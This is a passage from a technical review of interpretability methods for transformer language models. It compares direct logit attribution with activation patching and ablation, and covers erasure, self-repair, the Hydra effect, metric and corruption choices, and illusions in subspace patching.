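The AND and OR gates discussed earlier may explain why such an order fails. The ranking comes from removing one component at a time with all the others present, whereas the restoration starts with all of them absent. An input to an OR gate scores zero when removed alone, so it comes late in the order, even though the set needs one such input. An input to an AND gate scores highly but restores nothing until the gate's other inputs are restored too. A ranking by projection would have the same problem, because DLA scores a set by adding up its members'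 scores. A search over sets can therefore outperform rankings from single-component patching as well as projection rankings.

### Agreement on the direct path

In one study, projection and patching agreed almost perfectly. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 Small sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where a valid ending is any two-digit number above 32. They scored the model by the total probability of valid endings minus that of invalid ones, and this score averaged 81.7 percentage points. They corrupted each sentence by changing the last two digits of the start year to 01.

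They used a strict form of path patching, in which a component sent its corrupted output only to the logits and every later component still received the original. They also projected the component's output onto the tokens for the possible end years, which they call the logit lens but is direct logit attribution without the normalisation scale. For the three most important neurons of MLP layer 10, the two methods essentially agreed on which end years each neuron raised or lowered for each start year, though the magnitudes differed. The same was true of the sum of the top ten neurons, which roughly computed "greater than" together, although none did so alone.

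This agreement follows almost entirely from the algebra. If a component writes c on the original sentence and c′ on the corrupted one, patching its direct path changes the score by

w·c/σ − w·c′/σ′

where σ and σ′ are the normalisation scales before and after the patch, and a term for the rescaling of everything else in the stream is left out. If the scale hardly changes, what remains is the difference between two projections. No other influence can enter, since the method blocks every route through later components. The experiment was still worth doing, because Hanna and colleagues wanted to know whether normalisation distorted their projections, and it shows that it did not do so seriously. It supports DLA as a measure of direct effects. It could not have exposed an indirect effect of any size.

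Their other measurements show how much lies outside the direct path. They patched the direct path of each MLP layer separately from its routes through the later MLP layers in the circuit, and recorded how far performance dropped:

| MLP layer | Direct path patched | Routes through later MLP layers patched |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | 56% | 16% |

The order of the three layers by direct effect is the reverse of their order by indirect effect. The two columns add up to 53, 60 and 72, which only roughly estimate the total effects because drops in probability need not add up. By this estimate, ranking the layers by direct effect happens to give the right order but greatly exaggerates the differences. Layer 10 has four times the direct effect of layer 8 but only about 1.4 times its estimated total effect.

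The projections of the circuit's attention heads are more misleading. They favour the start year over every other token in the vocabulary. For a war that began in 1732, the top token is "32", which is not a valid end year. If the projection is read as support for an answer, the heads appear to support a wrong one. Hanna and colleagues interpret the same projection as a signal to the MLP layers, which turn it into a preference for later years. An MLP layer cannot read from other positions, so without these heads the final position would have no information about when the war began.

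## Interventions on later layers: erasure and compensation

Hanna and colleagues isolated the direct path by holding every later component fixed. The opposite approach is to change one component, let the later ones respond, and record each one's output. These experiments can show whether DLA and ablation give different results because later components cancel an earlier one's output or compensate for its loss.

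### Six heads that remove another head's output

Janiak and colleagues looked for erasure in GELU-4L, a four-layer model with a 512-dimensional residual stream. To follow a component's output through the model, they defined the projection ratio

PR(a, b) = a·b / |b|²

where b is what the component wrote and a is another vector, such as the residual stream at a later point. If b is (2, 0) and the stream is later (0.5, 7), the ratio is 1/4, so a quarter of b is still present. When a is another component's output, a negative ratio means that this component writes against b.

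They computed the ratios on 300 random samples of the training data. Head L0H2 (head 2 of layer 0, counting both from zero) stood out. The stream's ratio to its output rose to about 1 when the head wrote, stayed there through layer 1, and fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in that layer consistently cancelled part of L0H2's output. Their combined output had a median ratio of −0.907, so they typically removed about 91% of what L0H2 had written. The middle half of the samples ranged from −0.70 to −1.13, so the six heads sometimes removed more than L0H2 had written.

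Two components can also write in opposite directions because an earlier component drives both, a case Rushing and Nanda exclude from their definition of erasure. Janiak and colleagues tested for a causal link by subtracting L0H2's output from the stream that the six heads use to compute their value vectors. The ratio after layer 2 then stayed at 0.91, and they estimate that about 85% of the removal in that layer depends on this link. The ratio still fell after layer 2, so later components probably contribute to the erasure too.

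They then compared DLA scores for the model's top two predictions at every position in 30 texts. For the six heads, they counted only the part of the output that disappeared when L0H2 was hidden from them. The writer's scores and the erasers' scores had a correlation of −0.70, and the line of best fit had a slope of −0.61. On average, then, the six heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's score. Anyone who read L0H2's score alone would overstate its net contribution about two and a half times, even before considering other components. (The 91% refers to removal along L0H2's own output, and the 61% to the difference between two tokens' output directions, so the figures need not match.)

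### Four prompts on which the score does not change

Janiak and colleagues also searched for tokens whose output directions consistently align with L0H2's output. They chose "bottom", "State", "Church" and the double underscore that begins many Python method names, and wrote a prompt for each that made it the model's top prediction. For example, the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" gave "bottom" a logit 1.07 higher than that of "top".

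L0H2 had a substantial direct logit attribution (DLA) score in favour of the predicted token on all four prompts. Replacing the head's input with text from 300 unrelated samples hardly changed its score. If its score for "bottom" had depended on the cupboard in the prompt, it should have dropped. The same replacement drastically changed the score of the highest-scoring head on each prompt.

They conclude from this that L0H2 does not directly contribute to the four predictions, which is too strong if taken literally. They measured L0H2's projection in both runs, not the model's actual logit difference, so the test shows that L0H2 writes about the same amount along these directions whatever the text is. That amount still enters the logit sum, where the erasers' terms offset much of it. The test does rule out the claim that L0H2's score reflects something it computed from the prompt.

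The evidence for erasure comes from the projection ratios and the severed link. The test alone is not evidence of erasure, because a head that always wrote the same vector would give the same result if no later component removed it.

Matched baselines would have prevented this error. The difference between L0H2's output on the cupboard prompt and its output on unrelated text has a projection close to zero, as it should for a head that ignores the prompt. Janiak and colleagues instead recommend averaging over prompts with different correct answers and adding activation patching. Averaging helps because a constant push towards "bottom" works against the correct answer when that answer is "top".

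### Whether scarce width is the reason

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (Elhage et al., 2021) speculates that limited width leads a network to erase information. If this is right, erasure would result from the same crowding that produces superposition.

The GELU-4L experiment does not test this, because Janiak and colleagues studied one model of one width and did not check whether later components write anything new along the directions that the six heads clear. A more direct test would be to train similar models with wider residual streams and measure whether they erase less.

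Another plausible reason for the erasure is that it makes the predictions more accurate. L0H2's output favours "bottom" and "Church" on every text, which would distort the predictions if all of it reached the unembedding. Removing it after the early layers have used it would reduce this distortion, even if no later component reused the space. This explanation still involves overlapping directions, but here L0H2's output overlaps with the unembedding columns.

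### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues found compensation in the IOI circuit of GPT-2 Small. When they ablated the name movers, which copy "Mary" to the output, backup name movers began to copy the name. Negative name movers, which normally lower the name's logit, lowered it less. According to McDougall and colleagues, as summarised by Ahmad and colleagues, one negative name mover, head 10.7, suppresses whatever token the model is currently predicting. Without the name movers, that prediction is weaker, so the head has less to suppress.

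Rushing and Nanda doubt that the backups are a separate kind of head. On general text, these heads sometimes copy names without any ablation, and they also do this on the IOI task if they receive the residual stream as it was when the name movers read it. This suggests that backups and name movers respond to the same cue, and that the name movers usually respond first and remove it.

McGrath and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For every attention and MLP layer, they computed a DLA score for the model's top token and measured how far that token's logit fell under resample ablation. The two measures were only weakly correlated, except in late layers, and DLA was larger for most layers and prompts. They had expected the reverse, since removing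 a layer takes away its direct contribution and can also disrupt the layers that rely on it.

*The Hydra Effect* recomputed every later layer's DLA score in the ablated run to find the cause. In its example, removing attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The paper calls this compensation the Hydra effect. Many late MLP layers had been lowering the top token's logit, and they lowered it less after the ablation.

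Together, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit at the middle layers, where they were strongest. A layer there with a DLA score of 1 would then have a total effect of only about 0.3. Attention layers contributed considerably to the response to early ablations, but when layer 23 of 32 was ablated, almost all of the response came from MLP layers erasing less. The 70% therefore includes both backup behaviour and a reduction in erasure that was already happening before the ablation.

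Compensation causes misranking only where it is uneven. If it restored 70% of every component's effect, all the effects would shrink by the same factor and the ranking would not change. In Chinchilla, compensation varies with depth because the last layers have few or no later layers to compensate for them. The earliest layers differ for another reason, since they have large total effects but almost no direct effect.

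Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads result from dropout, a training method that disables random parts of a network. Chinchilla was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be necessary. McGrath and colleagues mention superposition only in a list of open questions, as an explanation that others had proposed, and do not test it.

### Noisy repair of single heads

Rushing and Nanda moved from whole layers to individual heads, and from factual prompts to general text. They define

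self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and the experimenter replaces its output with its output on an unrelated text. The direct effect falls by about 0.5. If the correct token's logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3.

They applied this to several model families, using a million tokens of text for most of the smaller models. For each head, they focused on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in later layers showed partial repair, but the amount varied greatly between heads, and between tokens for the same head. On some tokens the repair exceeded the original direct effect, so removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit. One head in Pythia-410M had substantial direct effects, but they did not predict the effect of ablation at all.

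Uneven repair can change how components rank by importance. Rushing and Nanda are less worried about studies that only need to separate important components from unimportant ones, because a few components matter far more than the rest. They expect these studies to misclassify mainly borderline components.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* traces some of the repair after a head is ablated to neurons in the last MLP layer. When head 10.11 in Pythia-160M was ablated, the neuron that compensated most on each token usually had a negative direct effect before the ablation and a less negative one afterwards. The paper calls this anti-erasure, because the neuron had been partly erasing the head's signal and does less of this once the signal is gone. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the last layer, restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect on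 over 40% of the selected tokens.

The compensating neurons differed from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Many other neurons also shifted slightly, in directions that largely cancelled. Rushing and Nanda picked the top neuron for each token after seeing how it had responded, so some of these neurons may have moved in the compensating direction by chance. They conclude that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

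Another experiment in the same paper gave a more regular result. Adding the output of head 21.1 in GPT-2 Medium to the residual stream that the same head reads reduced the head's direct effect in proportion to the amount added.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of the apparent disorder comes from ablation, because even a single method removes a different amount of signal on every prompt. They asked four instruction-tuned models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the asserted fact. They calculated the score by subtracting the average logit of the wrong answer's tokens from that of the right answer's tokens.

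In each model, one or two neurons accounted for much of the verdict. Replacing these neurons' activations with their values on the partner statement reduced the score by 53% to 57%. These neurons are called the core, and further experiments measured how later parts of the model respond to changes in it.

Suppose a core neuron has activation a on a statement and a′ on its partner. With m as the midpoint and Δ = a′ − a, setting the neuron to a value v gives a dose of

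λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

This puts the midpoint at 0, with 1 for the undisturbed neuron and −1 for a full swap, as before. Standard ablations also have doses, but the experimenter does not choose them. Take two made-up pairs, one with activations of 6 and 2 and the other with 4.5 and 3.5, in a dataset where the neuron's mean is 5. The doses on the first statement of each pair are:

| Core neuron set to | Pair with 6 and 2 | Pair with 4.5 and 3.5 |
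|---|---|---|
| Its own value | 1 | 1 |
| The partner's value | −1 | −1 |
| The dataset mean, 5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Zero | −2 | −8 |

Now let a later neuron contribute −0.5λ to the score. Undisturbed, it contributes −0.5. For the first pair, mean ablation changes this to −0.25, which looks like weak repair, and zero ablation changes it to +1, which looks like strong repair. For the second pair, mean ablation changes it to −1, the opposite of repair. The connection between the two neurons is the same throughout. (Real responses level off outside the range from −1 to 1, so the larger numbers are exaggerated.)

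Doses this far out occur in practice. In the four models, mean ablation of a core neuron produced doses of up to 5.1 in magnitude. In the IOI circuit, the dose fell outside the range from −1 to 1 on 40% of prompt pairs for name mover 9.6 and on 8% for name mover 9.9.

Ahmad and colleagues measured a later unit's contribution at a given dose by replacing its activation with its value on the partner statement, where they had given the core the same dose, and recording how far the score fell. They used this total effect instead of DLA. It is positive if the unit supports the right answer and negative if it opposes it. They fitted the line described earlier, E = own + γλ, to the results at doses 1, 0 and −1. The own term is the part that does not depend on the core. They call a unit with a negative γ a counterweight, and one with a positive γ, which passes the core's signal on, a relay.

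The strongest counterweight in Qwen2.5-7B is an example of standing opposition, because the neuron opposes the right answer both in the undisturbed model and after a full swap. Its own term is −1.79 and its γ is −1.16, so the line predicts −2.95 for the undisturbed model and −0.63 after the swap. The measured values are about −2.9 and −0.5. The swap only weakens the neuron's opposition, but a researcher who saw this rise of 2.4 in an ablation study might describe the neuron as starting to support the right answer.

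The experiments covered 81 later units (neurons, attention channels and other fixed directions), chosen because their weights promote or suppress words for truth or falsity. The slope γ differed reliably from zero for 68 of them, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The counterweights studied most closely responded the same way in versions of the models without instruction tuning.

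### What the straight line can show

Ahmad and colleagues use only the slope to decide that 68 units follow their law, so a unit with a curved response can pass the test and one with a perfectly flat response fails it.

They tested the shape separately by measuring the response at doses of ½ and −½ after they had fixed the lines. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance, depending on the model. Joining the nearest measured points predicted the same results with about a quarter of the lines' squared error, and a curve through the three fitted points did better still. The responses therefore bend, but only slightly, and including the bend in the fit typically changes γ by less than 3%. They accept that the test shows a smooth, nearly linear response and does not establish that a line is the correct form. It is still good evidence against a unit that stays inactive until half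 the signal is gone and then switches on.

A straight-line response is weaker evidence against backups in general, since the silent backup K in the earlier example also followed a straight line. One attention channel in Llama-3-8B contributes almost nothing in the undisturbed model and becomes slightly positive after the swap. It counts as a counterweight because its slope is −0.002. The same numbers are consistent with describing the channel as a very weak backup or as having its own support of 0.003, mostly cancelled by a standing opposition. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out units that are uncoupled in the undisturbed model and activate only under ablation.

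Standing opposition is therefore well supported for units like the Qwen neuron, which clearly oppose the right answer before any intervention, but it remains unproven as a general account of compensation. The strength of the opposition also differs widely between models. The steepest slope in Llama is 0.032, about 1/36 of the steepest in Qwen, although Qwen's score is only 2.4 times as large as Llama's.

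Ahmad and colleagues ran a check on the IOI circuit, whose heads other researchers had already labelled. They varied the dose of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 together and measured ten heads in the two layers above. Seven had nearly linear responses with negative slopes, two did not respond measurably, and one, negative name mover 11.10, had a curved response. The name movers appear to affect 11.10 largely through head 10.7. When 10.7 was also controlled, a line explained 97% of the variance in 11.10's response, up from 41%.

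Head 10.7 had a slope of −0.886, compared with −0.127 for the strongest backup name mover and about −0.32 for all seven backup name movers combined. By this measure, most of the compensation in the circuit comes from head 10.7 suppressing less, and much less comes from backups taking over. Ahmad and colleagues also classify the backups that passed their test as counterweights, but a negative slope does not show that a backup suppressed the correct name before the intervention.

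They also found that the weights partly predict the size of γ in the four larger models. The more closely a core neuron's output direction matched the weights with which a later unit reads the stream, the steeper the slope γ tended to be, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. This match, a virtual weight in the sense used earlier, predicts neither the sign of γ nor whether the connection is useful or interference, so the finding does not connect compensation to superposition.

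It is unclear whether doses explain the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw on general text, because a dose requires a pair of prompts with opposite answers and ordinary text does not come in such pairs. In addition, the four larger models were tested on only one task.

### Two figures for normalisation

The two studies measure different things about the final normalisation, so their percentages do not necessarily conflict. Rushing and Nanda found that it offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, while Ahmad and colleagues attribute to it at most 4.5% of the response they audited.

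Removing an attention head can change the scale that normalisation applies to the rest of the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda measured how much of the head's direct effect on the correct token's logit this change restored. When they removed one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, normalisation amplified the rest of the stream on 91% of the selected tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. No attention or MLP layer receives that head's output, so only normalisation could compensate for its removal.

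The 30% is a rough figure, which they present as a sign that the mechanism matters. They limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 because the raw values were too extreme to average. This can raise the average. For example, two tokens at −50% and +50% average 0%, but they average 25% once the negative value is set to 0.

Ahmad and colleagues instead asked how much of the change in one later unit's contribution could come from rescaling that unit's output. They checked one counterweight in each of three models. The 4.5% share comes from Qwen at a dose of −7, which is far outside the natural range. For doses up to a full swap, the largest share was 0.6%. In half of the cases they list, rescaling would have moved the contribution in the wrong direction.

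The same change in scale can produce both results. In the earlier example, a 2% amplification offset almost 40% of the loss from removing a component because it acted on the whole logit. But if a counterweight's contribution rises from −1.5 to +0.5, a 2% amplification explains none of that rise, since it would lower the contribution by 0.03, to −1.53.

Unlike a deletion, a swap replaces one activation with another and need not reduce the norm of the residual stream. On true statements in Gemma and Qwen, the norm grew as the dose moved further from 1. Ahmad and colleagues say their audit does not apply to ablations that delete a component, and they recommend holding the final scale fixed for those.

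## What activation patching can and cannot establish

Most of the comparisons so far use a patching or ablation ranking as the reference and measure how far DLA departs from it. But that ranking also depends on the experimenter's choices: which run receives the patch, what to insert, how to corrupt the prompt and which score to record. Changing any of these can change how the components of the same model rank.

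### Sufficient or necessary, given everything else

Denoising (restoring a clean activation in a corrupted run) and noising (the reverse) support different claims, and each can miss components for a different reason:

| Experiment | A large effect supports | A small effect may also mean |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising | The component is sufficient, together with what the corrupted run supplies | The component needs a partner that is still corrupted (AND gate) |
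| Noising | The component is necessary while its surroundings are clean | Another component can replace it (OR gate or backup) |

The corrupted run can supply much of the computation. On the IOI task, Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer, and then restored the clean values of the S-inhibition heads. The normalised logit difference rose to 1.04, slightly more than full recovery. These heads are therefore sufficient in this setting, but only because the corrupted run contains working name movers that respond to the restored signal.

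A component can have a large effect without being specific to the task. For example, the first MLP layer of GPT-2 strongly influences the output on any task. More generally, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that an intervention can show that changing a component changes the model's behaviour on the prompts tested, but does not single out that component as the mechanism.

### Patching and ablation measure different quantities

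Patching and ablation can disagree even when no component influences another. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for a score that is a plain sum:

s(x) = s₀(x) + β₁α₁(x) + β₂α₂(x) + …

Here αᵢ(x) is the strength with which component i writes its direction on input x, βᵢ is what one unit of that direction adds to the score, and s₀ is everything else. Patching component i from a donor input A into a receiver input B, or deleting it on B, changes the score by

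patching: βᵢ(αᵢ(A) − αᵢ(B))

ablation: −βᵢαᵢ(B)

Patching measures how much a component's contribution differs between the two inputs, while ablation measures how much it contributes on the receiver input. Either quantity can be large when the other is small.

Suppose two components have β = 1, and each writes −0.5 on the receiver and 1 on the donor, with s₀ = 0. The receiver's score is −1 and the donor's is 2, and the model's decision is the sign of the score. Patching either component raises the receiver's score to 0.5 and flips the decision. Ablating either one raises the score only to −0.5, which does not change the decision. Each component is therefore sufficient to change the decision under patching, though neither is necessary to maintain it under ablation.

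Khemais attributes this pattern to redundancy, but the effects add exactly, unlike those of redundant inputs to an OR gate. Patching both components changes the score by 3 and ablating both changes it by 1, in each case twice the single effect. The two methods disagree because the patch uses a replacement value of 1 and the ablation uses 0. A DLA score on the receiver is −0.5 for each component, which matches the ablation apart from its sign. Projecting the difference between the two inputs gives 1.5, which matches the patch. In this linear setting, matched baselines remove the disagreement completely.

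Khemais also trained small transformers to look up a value by its key, where a marker indicates whether the query shows the key itself or a disguised version of it. In one network, patching the output of the first MLP layer between the two formats flipped the answer on 85% of pairs. Ablating the same site through its weights left 57% of the receiver-format answers correct. Choosing between patching and ablation could therefore easily change this site's rank. The theorem does not fully explain the gap, because it assumes that nothing responds to the site, and later layers can respond to this one.

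### How the corruption changes the ranking

Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. One replaces key tokens with similar ones, as in the swap from "John" to "Mary". The other adds random noise to the tokens' embeddings, with three times the standard deviation of the embeddings themselves. They patched each attention head of GPT-2 Small on 500 IOI prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. With the probability of the correct name as the score, they detected these heads:

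| Heads in the published circuit | Detected with a replaced token | Detected with added noise |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers (3) | 1 | 0 |
| Duplicate-token heads (2) | 0 | 1 |
| S-inhibition heads (4) | 3 | 2 |
| Negative name movers (2) | 1 | 2 |
| Induction heads (2) | 1 | 1 |

Adding noise and replacing tokens each identified six of these 13 heads, but the two sets differed. In GPT-2 XL, restoring groups of MLP layers on factual prompts produced a clear peak around layer 16 with noise. The peak hardly stood out with token replacement, and across group sizes it was two to five times as high with noise.

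Noise may have broken the mechanism as well as hidden the information. On clean prompts, the name movers give the correct name an average of 0.58 of their attention. Replacing the token preserves this pattern but swaps the roles of the two names. With noise, the heads give 0.26 of their attention to one name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovers only 0.49 of the logit difference after noise, compared with 1.04 after a replacement. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and they recommend replacing tokens wherever the task allows it.

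The results also depend on which tokens the experimenter corrupts. Almost every variant of the method detected all three name movers when the experimenters changed the names in the first clause instead of the second "John". Corrupting the second "John" mainly changes which name the model should copy, whereas changing the names in the first clause changes which names are available to copy.

### How the metric changes the ranking

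Activation patching can miss components that oppose the correct answer if the effect is measured by that answer's probability. After the second "John" was replaced, the correct name had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. Negative name mover 11.10 scored −0.022, which did not reach the detection threshold of −0.027, but it was detected using logit difference. When the corrupted prompt contained three unrelated names, the probability dropped to 0.0005, and neither negative name mover was detected using probability.

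The choice of metric also affects which token positions seem important. In GPT-2 XL with replaced tokens, the summed effects at the subject's last token were 4.33 times those at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so switching the metric changed which position had the larger effect.

Measuring effects as probabilities also complicates tests of joint effects. Zhang and Nanda restored three, five or ten adjacent MLP layers at once and obtained peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sums of the single-layer effects. Layers that depend on one another, as in an AND gate, would produce this excess. But so could layers whose effects on the logits add, because a probability near zero rises slowly at first, then faster, as the logit grows.

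### A successful patch along an unused direction

The patches described so far replace the whole output of a component. Researchers looking for a single feature often replace only the part of an activation along one direction v, of length 1. If the activations on two prompts have projections p_A and p_B onto v, patching from A into B gives

patched activation = activation on B + (p_A − p_B)·v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that patching activations along a direction v can change the output as intended even if the model does not normally use v. For the patch to work, the activations must differ along v between the two inputs, and changing them along v must be able to affect the output. One component of v can account for the difference and another for the effect.

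Makelov and colleagues give the example of a network with three hidden neurons. It turns an input x into the activations (x, 0, x), then adds twice the second activation to the third, so its output is x. The first neuron varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so they call it dormant. Only the third carries the input through to the output.

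Suppose the receiver has x = 1 and the donor has x = 5, so the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Let v point equally along the first two neurons, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The patch then works as follows:

1. The projections onto v are 1/√2 and 5/√2, and they differ by 4/√2. The whole difference comes from the first neuron.
2. Adding 4/√2 times v to the receiver's activations adds 2 to each of the first two neurons, which gives (3, 2, 1).
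3. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly the donor's output.

The third neuron, which normally carries the signal, still has its old value of 1. Patching either the first or the second neuron alone would leave the output at 1. The combined direction works because it uses the variation in the first neuron to switch on the second.

### The same pattern in GPT-2 Small

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect on the IOI task, using prompts that differ only in the order of the two names in the first clause. MLP layer 8 lies between the S-inhibition heads, which pass on this order, and the name movers. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from this layer. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it has the desired effect. They ran it separately on the layer's neuron activations and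 on the residual stream after layer 8.

Each patch was scored by how far it reduced the logit difference between the two names and how often it made the model choose the wrong name. A 100% reduction removes the model's average preference for the correct name.

| What the experimenter patches | Reduction in logit difference | Wrong name chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
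| Only the part that can affect the layer's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All neurons of the MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part that the name movers' queries can read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space have no effect on its output. Removing the part of the direction that lies in this null space eliminated most of the patch's effect, even though that part does nothing on its own. Replacing the activations of all the neurons slightly increased the preference for the correct name. The direction in the residual stream lost little of its effect under the same checks. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random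 ones. Random weights cannot contain a name-order mechanism learned in training, so finding an effective direction does not establish that the layer has one.

### The reply and what survives of each side

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that activations generally vary in directions that do not affect the next layer, so a faithful direction can also have a component in the null space. Their counterexample is the third neuron in the small network, which everyone accepts as the true carrier. Only the combination (0, 2, 1) of the three neurons affects the output, and the third neuron's direction has a component of (0, 0.4, 0.2) along it. Patching with this component alone moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the test that Makelov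 and colleagues proposed would classify the true carrier as illusory.

This depends on leaving the fragment at its length of 0.45. Patching the subspace that the fragment spans requires a vector of length 1, which changes the activations to (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output to 5. The third neuron then passes the test. The illusory direction also passes, because its relevant part lies along (0, 2, 1) too, the only combination that affects the output, so the test cannot distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues note that a rotation of the hidden layer can put the illusory direction in the role of the faithful one, so the labels in the example depend on the choice of axes. In GPT-2, however, the MLP layer and the residual stream are separate parts of the architecture, and no rotation within one layer exchanges them.

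Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. Patching the MLP layer made the model output the wrong name at most 4.2% of the time, while their own work with DAS routinely achieves much higher rates, including about 85% in one study. They conclude that the search failed to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that this measure, the flip rate, is too strict for one component among several. The logit difference between the correct and wrong names averages about 3.5, and a 46.7% reduction leaves about 1.9, so the model still outputs the correct name.

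Wu and colleagues' objection still applies to anyone who presents this MLP direction as a full explanation of the behaviour, since it would fail their usual standard. They are also right that having a part in the null space does not by itself discredit a direction. However, a successful patch along a chosen direction does not show that the unpatched model uses that direction, and this part of the original argument still holds. The strongest evidence for it is the failure of the whole-layer patch. The argument does not apply directly to rankings of whole components, because an experimenter who replaces a component's entire output does not choose a direction.

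### How superposition makes the choice harder

Makelov and colleagues point out that when features are in superposition, experimenters have to search a continuous space for directions that nobody can list in advance. The search may return a direction that has the expected effect when patched, but for the wrong reason. Experimenters would rarely need this search if each neuron represented one feature, because they could patch neurons instead.

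Even the correct directions interfere with one another. In the earlier example, three features lie in two dimensions, 120 degrees apart. Only the second feature is active on the donor prompt, with strength 1, and none is active on the receiver. An experimenter patches along the first feature's direction, expecting no change because that feature is inactive on both prompts. But the donor's activation has a projection of −0.5 onto that direction, so the patch writes −0.5 along it. A ReLU reader of the second and third features then gets 0.25 for each. The patch has transferred a quarter of the second feature, which the experimenter did not target, and the third now appears active although it was inactive on both prompts.

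When feature directions overlap, the effect of patching one feature's direction includes contributions from other features that differ between the prompts. Direct logit attribution (DLA) scores contain similar incidental terms, but in patching the intervention itself also introduces interference. Patching a whole component avoids this problem but doesn't show which of its features mattered.

### States that no prompt produces

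Both examples end with activations that the network might never reach on its own. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is hard to avoid when patching individual coordinates. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. If the experimenter takes the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), the patched point is (1, 1), which lies outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. With enough patches, this happens for every shape except a box aligned with the axes. Grant, Han and colleagues also measured three popular methods, including a version of DAS, and found that patched activations differed from natural ones more than natural ones differed among themselves.

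The proof concerns coordinates within one activation, but replacing a whole component's output can have a similar effect on the residual stream. The inserted vector and the rest of the stream each occur naturally on some prompt, but they may never occur together.

Grant and colleagues classify departures from natural activations as harmless or pernicious. A departure is harmless to a claim about the output if later layers are insensitive to it. It is pernicious if it activates a pathway that natural inputs do not use, which can even produce the behaviour that the experimenter predicted. In the three-neuron network, natural activations always have the form (x, 0, x). Neither (1, 0, 5), which results from patching only the third neuron, nor the illusory patch's (3, 2, 1) has this form. The departure in (1, 0, 5) is harmless because the first neuron has no connection to the output, but the one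 in (3, 2, 1) is pernicious because it acts through the second neuron, which is dormant on natural inputs. A large distance from natural activations is therefore a reason for caution, but it is not enough to determine whether the result is wrong.

DLA avoids this problem because it describes an undisturbed run.

### A case for projections

In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) chose logit attribution over patching to find the heads that resolve conflicting evidence badly. They gave language models examples such as "8 ? 6 = 14" and "3 ? 5 = 8", from which the model has to infer that the question mark means addition. One example followed a different rule, such as "7 ? 2 = 5".

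Jiao and colleagues argue that patching would pick out the wrong heads. If an early head passes on the conflict between the correct and corrupted rules, replacing its output with the output from a prompt without the bad example removes the conflict before later heads can resolve it. The answer improves and the early head scores highly, even though it did not help resolve the conflict. Jiao and colleagues instead projected each head's output onto the two rules and ranked the heads by how much less their outputs favored the correct rule when a single example was wrong. This method also compares prompts with and without the bad example, so its baseline matches that of patching.

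The early head's patching score correctly measures its total effect, but they asked what each head writes given the evidence it actually receives. Their argument therefore supports measuring direct effects rather than total effects, but it does not rule out interventions. Patching only a head's direct path to the logits would also leave the conflict in place for every other head, and would give nearly the same ranking as their projection.

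The heads Jiao and colleagues identified were mostly in late layers, but this is weak evidence of a separate late stage, because a projection onto the output tends to favour late heads anyway. They accept that logit attribution does not guarantee causal influence, so they tested the heads by ablation. Removing the top five improved performance on corrupted prompts by a relative 10.33% in the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B. In the other three models the gain was between 0.93% and 1.58%, and in both Llama models it was smaller than the reported uncertainty. Removing five random heads slightly reduced performance in all four models. The projection found influential heads in one model, but the evidence for the other three is weak.

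### Controls for a fair comparison

A low correlation between DLA and patching is informative about the model only if the two methods would agree in the absence of indirect effects. That requires several controls:

- Both methods should score the same components at the same token positions, on prompts of equal length, with the same logit difference and the same treatment of signs.
- The baselines should match, so the projection should use the difference between a component's outputs on the two prompts.
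- The experimenter should also patch each component's direct path with everything later held fixed, including the normalisation scale. The result should equal the projected difference, and a mismatch points to an error in the set-up. Subtracting it from the total effect leaves the indirect effect, plus any change due to normalisation.
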